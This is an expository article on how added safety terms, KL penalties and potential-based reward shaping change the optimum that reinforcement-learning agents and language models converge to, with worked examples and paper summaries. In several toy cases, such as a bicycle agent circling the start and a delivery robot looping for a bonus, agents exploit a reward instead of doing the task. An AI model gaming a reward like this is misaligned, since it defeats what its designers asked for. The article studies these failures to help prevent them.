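# When Safety Terms Added to a Training Objective Change What a Model Converges To

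## What it means for an added term to change the result of training

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to improve a single score. The task objective is the score that training would optimise without any safety additions, such as the number of games won or the approval of human raters. Developers often add a safety term, which may be a penalty for harm, a bonus for caution, or a term that favours staying close to a model they already trust. Training then optimises the combined objective, which is the task objective plus the safety term multiplied by a weight. Weighted sums are also common outside safety work. *You Only Train Once* (2025) found that 10 of the first 20 papers listed in the online proceedings of CVPR 2024, a large computer vision conference, optimise a weighted sum of distinct losses.

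Adding a term changes the training objective, so training may converge to a different solution. The best solution may stay exactly the same, training may reach the safe solution the designers intended, or it may settle on one that neither the task nor the safety requirement called for. Telling these outcomes apart takes some vocabulary, most of it from reinforcement learning and optimisation theory.

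### Policies, rewards and language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. Having the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is one policy, and flipping the switch at random is another.

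The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 three steps away adds 72.9 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy. Several policies can be optimal, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) often works with the set of optimal policies instead of a single one.

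Language models fit this picture with little adjustment. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the rule that links them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, therefore uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. Training in practice differs from the thermostat example. Lambert explains that developers usually reward a whole response, not each token, and usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

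According to Lambert, the most common addition to the reward in this setting is a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its formula is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a reference model, the fixed model that developers want to stay near, gives two possible next tokens 50% each, while the policy in training gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence of the policy from the reference is then about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The divergence of the reference from the policy is about 0.51, so the direction matters. The combined objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where the developer chooses the weight β. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) writes out this objective for language models but sets β to zero in the same passage, so the penalty in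 its formula has no effect on training.

### A loss, a limit and a running problem

Much of machine learning trains a model by minimizing a loss. Reinforcement learning maximizes a return, which is the same as minimizing the negative of that return. The gradient of a loss consists of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill. Training can stop at a stationary point, where every slope is zero, even if a better point exists.

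A problem with one variable is enough to show most of what can happen. Let x be the speed of a machine, chosen to minimise the loss (x − 2)². The slope is 2(x − 2), so the only stationary point is x = 2, where the loss is 0. This is the task optimum. Now suppose the machine endangers people nearby at any speed above 1, so safety requires x to be at most 1. This requirement is a constraint, which means it rules out higher speeds entirely instead of just raising their loss. Among the speeds that remain, the loss is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 1, so x = 1 is the constrained optimum.

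The slope of the task loss at x = 1 is −2, so descent on the task loss alone would move x past the limit, and only the constraint stops it. The KKT conditions describe this balance between slope and limit in general. A constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable task loss falls as the constraint loosens. Here, moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best loss from 1 to 0.9801, or about two units of loss per unit of limit.

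### Four senses of "unchanged"

The claim that a safety term leaves the optimum unchanged can mean at least four things, and proving one of them seldom shows whether the others are true.

An added term can leave the result of training unchanged in the sense that the combined objective has exactly the same set of optimal policies as the task alone. Skalse and colleagues characterise exactly which changes to a reward have this property in a given environment. They add that practical algorithms may miss the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire ranking of policies. Preserving the optimal set suits a term meant to speed up learning, because any optimal policy the optimiser finds is also optimal for the task. It is an odd property to want in a safety term, because a term that preserves the whole set cannot favour a careful optimal policy over a reckless one, and so adds no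 safety at the optimum. Such a term can only help while the agent is still learning, or when the optimiser falls short of the optimum.

A weaker claim is that at least one task optimum remains optimal under the combined objective. For example, if a robot has two equally short routes and one runs through a vase, a small penalty for breakage removes that route from the optimal set and keeps the other, without reducing task performance. This property suits a term meant only to break ties. It does not guarantee that the optimiser will return a task optimum, because the combined objective may rank a policy that is worse for the task equal to the surviving optimum, and the optimiser may then return either.

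If the clean route is instead one step longer, with a penalty of 1 per step and 5 for breakage, the robot takes the longer route. None of the routes that were best for the task alone is still best under the combined objective. The designers wanted this result, because the robot now takes the constrained optimum, the best route among those that break nothing. For a hard safety requirement, the combined objective should have exactly that optimum. In *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems I*, Dolgopolik and Fominyh (2019) ask when a penalty "does not distort information about minimisers" of the constrained problem. They call a penalty globally exact if, from some finite weight upwards, the penalised and constrained problems have the same set of best solutions.

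Statements about best solutions help only if training finds those solutions, which nobody can promise with neural networks. Dolgopolik and Fominyh point out that optimisation methods often reach only local minimisers or stationary points, so they look for penalties whose stationary points also match those of the constrained problem. Potential-based shaping, a well-known addition to a reward, has a similar property with respect to the task objective. It comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, where the potential is a number the designer assigns to each state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that, for discounted returns, this shaping leaves both the policy gradient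 and the optimal policy unchanged. An unchanged gradient means unchanged stationary points, and for models trained by gradient methods, such as large language models, these matter more than an unchanged optimum that training may never reach.

Whether a safety term "distorts" training depends on which optimum the result is compared with. The robot's detour is a distortion relative to the task optimum but correct relative to the constrained one, and designers mostly add safety terms because they want different behaviour. In the running problem, a run that ends at x = 1 misses the task optimum but reaches the constrained one, while a run that ends at 1.5 misses both. A run that ends at 0.5 obeys the limit, but its loss is 2.25 when the limit allows 1.

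Some safety terms do not represent a limit that the model must meet. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements but accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. In such cases, the optimum of the combined objective is what the designers want, provided they chose the weight knowing what it would trade away.

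### Why a change can go unnoticed

If a safety term moves training to an optimum that nobody wanted, the combined loss that developers normally watch does not reveal it, because that loss can fall smoothly whichever optimum training approaches. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) observes that people hardly ever plot the separate losses against each other. In one version of its toy example, changing the weight moved solutions between two clusters, each of which neglected one of the two losses, and never produced a balance between them. A developer who saw only the total would probably conclude that the weight needed more tuning, or would stop the run early at a point where the numbers looked acceptable.

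The weight is also a poor guide, because a weight of 0.3 doesn't specify a level of safety, whereas a constraint such as "x at most 1" is in the units of the quantity that matters and anyone can check it. The weight sets the rate at which training trades task performance for safety, and the level of safety reached is, as Ramirez and colleagues put it, a byproduct. They replicate an experiment in which the designers wanted at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, and finding a weight that came close enough took seven training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Their example is a language model that is required to produce no unsafe responses and ends up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness.

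Training on the combined objective produces one model, and we can't tell from that model alone where the task optimum it moved away from or the constrained optimum it failed to reach lies. In the running problem, we can work out by hand that the task optimum is 2 and the constrained optimum is 1. For a large neural network, nobody knows either one. Training a second model without the safety term helps somewhat, but it gives only an estimate of the task optimum and leaves the constrained optimum unknown.

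### Three causes of a bad result

When a model trained with a safety term disappoints, the term may have moved the optimum, the code may be optimising something other than the intended objective, or training may have stopped too soon. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

If an added term moves the optimum of the training objective, correct code and unlimited training won't move it back. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back once gives a total of 1. Without discounting, repeating this forever gives more reward than reaching the goal, however large the goal's finite reward is. The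 slides also quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who had this problem in a bicycle simulation in 1998. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. More training could only have made it better at circling. The added reward in these examples was for progress, but the same arithmetic would apply to a safety term.

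When the code departs from the objective on paper, theorems about that objective no longer apply to the run. Suppose a bug in the running example replaces the slope with zero whenever x exceeds 1.5. Gradient descent on the task loss, from x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, then stops at about 1.58, although (x − 2)² has no stationary point there. Such a discrepancy can also be deliberate. Many reinforcement learning methods use approximate gradients to reduce noise, and Schulman and colleagues warn that bias in those estimates can lead an algorithm to a solution that is not even a local optimum, however much data it has. Comparing the code's update with the gradient of the written formula can reveal the discrepancy.

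Unfinished training can make a result look better or worse than the one training would converge to. Suppose a developer trains on the task loss alone, with correct code and the same start and step size. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so x moves to 0.4, then 0.72, then 0.976, then 1.18. If the developer stops after three steps, the result obeys the safety limit even though nothing in the loss refers to it, but a fourth step breaks the limit. Running for longer is the obvious way to check whether training has finished, and usually the easiest, but a slow stretch of training can look very much like the end of it.

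## Added rewards that provably leave the optimal policy unchanged

The designer can stop the bicycle from circling for its bonus by also subtracting 3 for every step in the wrong direction. In the repaired version that Klassen presents, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −4. Going forward and back once therefore gives −2, the same as before the designer added anything, so circling no longer earns a net reward.

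Potential-based shaping makes this repair general. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, a move from s to a next state s′ earns the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whatever the task reward and however the environment responds to actions. Porteus had a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), but work on reinforcement learning mostly builds on the 1999 version.

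### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a run through four states, s₀ to s₃. The added rewards, with their discounts, come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. In a run that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The return then changes only by −Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) sets out. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so the expected return of every policy changes by the same amount.

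A small example shows how such a reward differs from a plain bonus. A delivery robot starts in a hall, drives to a safe bay away from people, and then drives to a dock. There it can either deliver its package, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, or drive back to the hall and start again. No other move has a reward, and γ is 0.9. Delivering on the first pass is the third move, so it is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

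The designer likes to see the robot in the bay and adds a bonus of 4 each time it enters. One lap takes three moves, so circling forever now gives 4 × (1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + …), or about 14.76, while delivering on the first pass gives 12.1. The best policy under the combined objective never delivers anything, and any bonus above about 3.01 has this effect.

In the potential-based version, the bay has potential 4 and every other state has potential 0. Entering the bay adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 4 one step later, which discounts to 3.6, so a lap adds nothing.

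| What the robot does | Task alone | Plain bonus of 4 | Potential of 4 on the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers on the first pass | 8.10 | 12.10 | 8.10 |
| Does one extra lap, then delivers | 5.90 | 12.82 | 5.90 |
| Circles forever | 0 | 14.76 | 0 |

A second proof works state by state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows:

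Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The equation has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so the shaped values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that the values of any policy shift in the same way. A policy that falls 2 short of the best return still falls 2 short after shaping, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

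### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If F is not potential-based, then adding it changes the optimum for at least one combination of transition probabilities and task reward. F may still be harmless in other environments, including the designer's.

A small example shows why. Two routes lead from the same start to the same end in two steps each, and an added reward gives 3 more in total on the upper route. No potential-based term could do this, because its total depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps. If the task reward gives 1 more on the lower route, that route is optimal for the task, but the upper route is optimal for the combined objective. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rule out this case, but the same term is safe to add if the designer knows that the task reward gives 5 more on the lower route.

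Doubling the task reward, which means adding the task reward to itself, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Yet Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that no potential-based term can reproduce this addition in general. The characterisation by Skalse and colleagues covers cases like these. If a safety term is not potential-based, the designer therefore loses the guarantee that holds in every environment and has to examine the actual one.

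The 1999 proof assumes no knowledge of the environment, so it has to allow for a world in which any state can follow any other. Designers usually know more than that. In a grid of rooms, for instance, an agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues show that such partial knowledge often doesn't allow terms other than potential-based ones. If the designer knows only that certain transitions are impossible, potential-based terms with bounded potentials are still the only ones that always preserve the set of optimal policies. This holds provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. A designer who knows the layout of the grid but not where its walls are therefore has no additional terms to choose from.

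### Conditions that the guarantee needs

The cancellation is exact on paper, and fairly small departures from the formula undo it.

Problems most often arise in runs that end. After N steps, the remainder includes γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on the state where the policy ends the run. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a start with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the last move to zero, but this fails because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. The potential of the final state itself has to be zero. This also applies to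 runs that the training code cuts off at a fixed length. Any state can be the last in such runs, but its potential needs to be zero only in the runs that stop there.

Requiring terminal states to have zero potential can cancel the effect of a safety term. Suppose a designer gives a cliff edge a potential of −10 to keep a robot away from it, and a fall ends the run. With γ at 0.9, stepping to the edge from a state with potential 0 adds a reward of −9. Falling then takes the robot from potential −10 to 0, which adds 10, or 9 after one step of discounting, and so cancels the penalty. If the designer also gives the bottom of the cliff a potential of −10, the fall adds back only 0.9. The robot is left with a net penalty, but the term no longer preserves the optimal policy. A penalty for failure can deter the optimal policy only by breaking the zero-potential condition in this way.

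Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one the agent learns with. If the delivery robot discounts at 0.9 but its programmer leaves γ out of the shaping formula, entering the bay gives the robot 4 and leaving takes away 3.6 after discounting, a net gain of 0.4 per lap. That is too little to matter here, but with a potential of 40 the gain is 4 per lap, and the robot goes back to circling. Without discounting, the standard proof must also assume that every policy eventually reaches the end of the run.

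Many systems learn their potentials during training, so the potentials change. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds if the sum uses the value each state's potential had when the agent arrived there. If the bay has potential 4 when the robot arrives and 1 by the time it leaves, the code has to subtract 4 on departure. If it subtracts the current value, 1, the visit leaves a surplus of 2.7. The potential never has to converge, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

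Their proof, like the others in this line of work, assumes an agent that chooses actions by comparing their values. An agent that stops to ask for help whenever a value drops below a fixed threshold would behave differently after shaping, because shaping changes all the values.

Modern training uses techniques that the early proofs didn't cover, such as replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse, and the routine rescaling of rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees still hold under these two techniques. Rescaling could break them if the code divides the reward for entering the bay by one number and the penalty for leaving it by another, because the two would no longer cancel.

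### Advice about actions

Designers often want to reward an action rather than a state, such as braking when a person is near. A potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action allows this, but the added rewards then total −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of first action. Suppose braking is worth 5 for the task and driving on is worth 4. If braking has potential 3 and driving on has 0, the shaped values are 2 and 4, so driving on now has the higher value. To choose correctly, the agent must add the potential back before comparing the actions.

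In 2015 Harutyunyan and co-authors published a method that seemed to avoid this step and accept any advice. The agent learns an action-dependent potential during training, using the negative of the advice as the reward for that potential. Once it has learned the potential, the shaping term equals the advice on average. They argued that the agent only has to correct for the potential's initial value, so it needs no correction if that value is zero.

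Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The correction at each step is the current potential, and the initial value is right only for the first action. As the potential moves away from zero, the agent comes to act on what is in effect a plain bonus.

They confirmed this in a grid of four squares, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and deliberately bad advice adds a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest route, even with extra exploration. Agents that added the current potential back did. The 2015 experiments did not expose the problem because they used only helpful advice, which sped up learning. A test can't show that an added reward has changed the optimal policy if that reward favors the same behavior as the task.

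Even with good advice, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the potential that the agent adds back differs from the older one that shaped its rewards.

Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) is a simpler method that keeps the advice out of the task reward. The agent learns the task values from the task reward alone and learns the value of following the advice separately. To pick an action, it adds the two, with a weight on the advice. The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps over training, so by the end only the task values determine the action. PIES agents found the shortest route despite bad advice, and they learned faster with good advice on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. In the four-square grid, however, the best decay speed depended on the quality of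 the advice. The best setting removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell in advance which setting to use.

### The same optimum with a worse result

Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still change how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping with a fixed potential produces the same learning updates as starting the agent's value estimates at that potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at those values. If the guess is perfect, meaning that each state's potential equals the best return available from it, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero, all other actions have negative values, and the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

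Ng, Harada and Russell reported substantial reductions in learning time with much rougher guesses, based on the distance to a goal in a grid. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found only a marginal gain in speed, although the potential-based terms were less sensitive to their scale than ordinary bonuses. Devlin and Kudenko note that when several agents learn together, shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria (outcomes that no agent can improve on by changing only its own behaviour) but can change which of them the group reaches.

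Shaping can also make the result worse. The clearest evidence comes from Forbes and colleagues' experiments in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to explore a great deal before it scores any points. Researchers therefore usually add an exploration bonus. Forbes and colleagues used random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. RND can change which policy is optimal, and agents trained with it tend to seek out danger in the game, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

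Forbes and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and compared the plain RND bonus with versions that preserve the optimal policies. They ran most methods 20 times, and each run took about 30 hours. They plot the scores as learning curves and compare the methods with significance tests.

- Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) pays the bonus during the game and takes all of it back on the last step. It never scored a point in either of its versions, each of which had a single run.
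- Generalized reward matching (GRM) takes each bonus back after a delay, and the best delay in preliminary runs was one step. Over 10 runs each, both versions scored significantly below plain RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031).
- PIES, adapted to shrink the weight of the bonus to zero by the middle of training, did well early on. Its score fell rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered. The final difference from plain RND just missed significance (p = 0.059).

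PBIM failed for a reason the theorem does not cover. It subtracts early bonuses at the end of the game, and to undo the discounting it must divide each bonus by γ once for every step in between. With γ at 0.99 and games of up to 4,500 steps, the final subtraction can reach the order of 10¹⁹. The sum still cancels in theory, but the agent learns from samples, and a single number that large swamps everything else in them. The PBIM agents settled on standing still almost immediately.

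The decline of PIES is harder to attribute to a numerical accident. Its agents performed worse just as their objective came to match the task, presumably because they still needed an incentive to explore.

Forbes and colleagues propose an alternative called action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). It uses the agent's estimates of task value and alters the bonus only where the bonus would change which actions look better than the agent's current behaviour. ADOPS lowers the bonus for an action that is worse for the task until the action is also worse in total, and raises the bonus where necessary so that an action at least as good for the task stays at least as good in total. The total bonus can depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods don't allow.

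All three versions of ADOPS scored well above PIES (p < 0.0001 for each). The best version, which phases in the correction as the value estimates improve, also beat plain RND (p = 0.038). The win over RND is modest evidence because it comes from one game and is one of several comparisons. RND also ran at its default weight, which the early success of PIES suggests was too high. The guarantee behind ADOPS is also weaker in practice, because its proof assumes that the value estimates are exact and that training settles only on policies that are stable against small changes.

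The evidence that the older methods failed is much stronger. All of them preserved the set of optimal policies, but none produced a better player than a bonus that doesn't preserve it.

### Why such a term cannot make the optimum safer

Suppose the delivery robot also has a shortcut from the hall straight to the dock, through an area where people work. The shortcut lets it deliver on its second move, which is worth 9, while the route through the bay is worth 8.1. If a designer tries to encourage the bay route by giving the bay a potential of 4, or even 400, the two routes are still worth 9 and 8.1. Raising the weight of a potential-based term doesn't help, because the rewards it adds still cancel. The gap in value between any two policies also stays the same, so the bay route doesn't get any closer to being optimal.

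The potential can still affect behaviour during training. A high initial value on the bay would tend to send the robot there in its early runs, which could spare people some near misses. As the robot gathers experience of both routes, its estimates approach the true values and it switches to the shortcut, unless training stops first.

A plain bonus of 2 for entering the bay makes the robot deliver through the bay, as the designer wanted. That route is then worth 10.1, compared with 9 for the shortcut and about 7.4 for circling forever. The bonus fails the potential-based test, as any added reward that changes the optimal policy must. If the bonus is below 0.9, the robot still takes the shortcut, and if it is above about 3.01, the robot circles forever and never delivers the package.

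## Potential-based terms in language-model training

Text generation suits the theorem unusually well. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe an environment that only appends each new token to the text, until an end-of-text token ends the episode. With the usual discount factor of 1, a potential-based term adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each token, and over a whole answer these rewards sum to

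Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt).

The circling that ruined the delivery robot's bonus can't happen here, because text only grows and no state ever recurs. What matters is whether the final potential is zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026) includes a proof for the software that steers a language-model agent. With the final potential fixed at zero, shaping changes the objective only by a constant. (The experiments set every potential to zero, so they don't test shaping itself.)

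Suppose a classifier scores partial answers from 0 (harmless) to −1 (certainly harmful), and a designer uses the score as the potential. A slightly suspicious prompt scores −0.2. A harmful answer takes the score to −0.6 and then to −0.9, while a refusal takes it to −0.1 and then to 0. If finished answers have potential 0, the harmful answer gets 0.9 back at the end-of-text token, and both answers receive a total of 0.2. If finished answers keep their classifier scores, the harmful answer receives −0.7 and the refusal 0.2. The second version is an ordinary penalty for harmful answers. The designer may well want that, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

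Any score for a whole answer fits the potential-based formula if the designer sets the potential to zero until the answer is complete and then to the score. The formula therefore guarantees nothing without the condition on the final potential. Code that resets the potential only at the end-of-text token will not reset it for answers cut off by a length limit.

### Offsets that depend only on the prompt

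When the final potential is zero, the remaining term, −Φ(prompt), is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Training on human preferences has a closely related invariance. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It assumes that, for a prompt x, the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Under the usual formula, the probability is 73% for rewards of 2 and 1, and also for 7 and 6.

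Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither these preferences nor the best policy. The best policy here is the one that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, and it has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. An offset f(x) multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so it cancels.

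By the same formula, an added reward changes the best policy if it differs between two answers that the reference model might give to the same prompt, because it then changes the ratio of their probabilities. With a KL penalty there is only one best policy, so the added reward can't merely break ties between equally good policies.

Preference data can't determine the offset either, because a reward model with a different offset for each prompt would fit the data equally well. A developer therefore can't treat a learned reward of zero as the border between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

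The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues extends this invariance from whole answers to tokens. For the best policy π,

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the best value attainable from a state, including the KL penalty, and is zero at the end of the text. The left side is thus a shaped version of the task reward, with V as the potential. This lets developers read a reward for each token from a model that learned only from comparisons of whole answers. In one example, a summary gave a salary offer as 250k instead of 38k, and the log-ratio picked out the wrong figure. That is a single hand-picked case from a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

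*RED* (2024) uses an existing reward model for the same purpose. Each token's reward is the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the text. These rewards sum to the score of the finished answer minus that of the prompt, so the best policy is unchanged. They replace the task reward instead of adding to it, so the method is not shaping with a nonzero final potential. Keeping the task reward and adding shaping would give the same rewards if the potential equaled the score of the partial text and was set to zero at the end.

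Shaping also preserves any faults in the underlying reward. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the log-probabilities of a model trained on demonstrations equal an inferred task reward plus a potential-based term that ends at zero. Log-probabilities are never positive, so long answers tend to have lower totals. Ten tokens with a probability of 50% each total −6.9, and twenty total −13.9. Training to maximise this total therefore favours short answers, and so would training on the inferred reward, because the two totals differ only by a constant for a given prompt. To cancel this bias, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of an earlier checkpoint, which also changes the underlying reward.

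### Why GRPO ignores these offsets

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is widely used to train models on problems with checkable answers. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and updates the model using each answer's advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) defines the advantage as the answer's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 above or below it. Adding 5 to every reward raises the mean to 5.5 but does not change these distances or the standard deviation. A constant added to every reward therefore cancels in every sampled group, not just on average, although dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective in other ways.

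When GRPO uses one reward per answer, developers can test a shaping term by checking whether it changes the advantages. A potential-based term with a final potential of zero adds the same amount to every answer in the group, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. Such a term can affect training, including its speed, only with a method that credits tokens separately. If a term does change GRPO's advantages, it must give different amounts to different answers to the same prompt, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

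### A thinking bonus that claims invariance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the guarantee for a bonus that does change GRPO's advantages. They wanted models to reason in a more orderly way as well as to answer correctly. They used a language model to compare reasoning traces that had led to correct answers, and trained a reward model on about 103,000 of these comparisons. The combined reward is

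r = v(1 − α + αb),

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the reward model's score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. Their theorem states that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies for correctness alone.

Two correct answers to the same prompt might receive bonuses of 0.2 and 0.8. Correctness alone gives both a reward of 1, so always giving the first answer, always giving the second and any mixture of the two are all optimal policies. The combined rewards are 0.84 and 0.96, so of these policies only always giving the second answer can still be optimal. The theorem is therefore false as stated, because adding the bonus has shrunk the set of optimal policies.

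The proof mishandles the end of the answer. Zhang and colleagues use the bonus of the partial text as the potential and correctly find that the sum over a whole answer equals the bonus of the finished answer. The final potential is therefore not zero, and the total differs from one answer to the next. Their potential also counts only if the finished answer is correct, which the partial text doesn't determine. The rest of the proof repeats the 1999 Bellman argument and does not address the final state.

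A weaker claim still holds because the formula multiplies the bonus by correctness. Every correct answer gets more than 0.8 and every wrong one gets 0. So if some policy can answer every prompt correctly, any policy that is best for the combined reward is also best for correctness, and the bonus only affects which correct answers score highest. With a plain sum such as 0.4v + 0.6b, a wrong answer with a bonus of 0.9 would get 0.54, more than the 0.46 for a correct answer with a bonus of 0.1.

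The surviving claim is weaker for real models because they can't answer everything correctly. Suppose a model can adopt one reasoning style that is right 95% of the time with a bonus of 0.2, or another that is right 90% of the time with a bonus of 0.8. The expected rewards are 0.798 and 0.864, so training favours the less accurate style. The KL penalty in the training objective also removes the ties. If the reference model gives equal probability to the two correct answers and β is 0.1, the best policy for correctness alone keeps them equal, while the best policy for the combined reward favours the second by about 77% to 23%.

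The bonus can still be useful. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 44.0%, when trained on correctness alone, to 46.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 20.4% to 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the bonus separating one correct answer from another, which it can do only by changing which policies are optimal.

### Potentials that models write or learn

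Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, state the conditions more carefully. They trained a model to estimate how much text is still to come, on a scale from −1 (a great deal) to 0 (none). They note that adding a length penalty to the objective makes shorter answers score higher, whereas using the estimate as a potential leaves the task unchanged. For the second use, they require that the potential be zero at the end of the text, that the shaping term use the same discount as the return, and that the potential stay fixed while the policy trains. They did not use the estimate in reinforcement learning, so whether it would help is unknown.

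*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same two conditions, on the discount and the final potential, for agents' intermediate rewards. The discount is easy to get wrong in language-model training. If the training doesn't discount but the shaping formula keeps a γ of 0.999, a thousandth of the potential is left uncancelled at each token. Over 1,000 tokens with an average potential of −0.5, this adds about 0.5 to the reward, half of what a correct answer usually earns. A term meant to mark progress towards the end of the text would then reward long answers.

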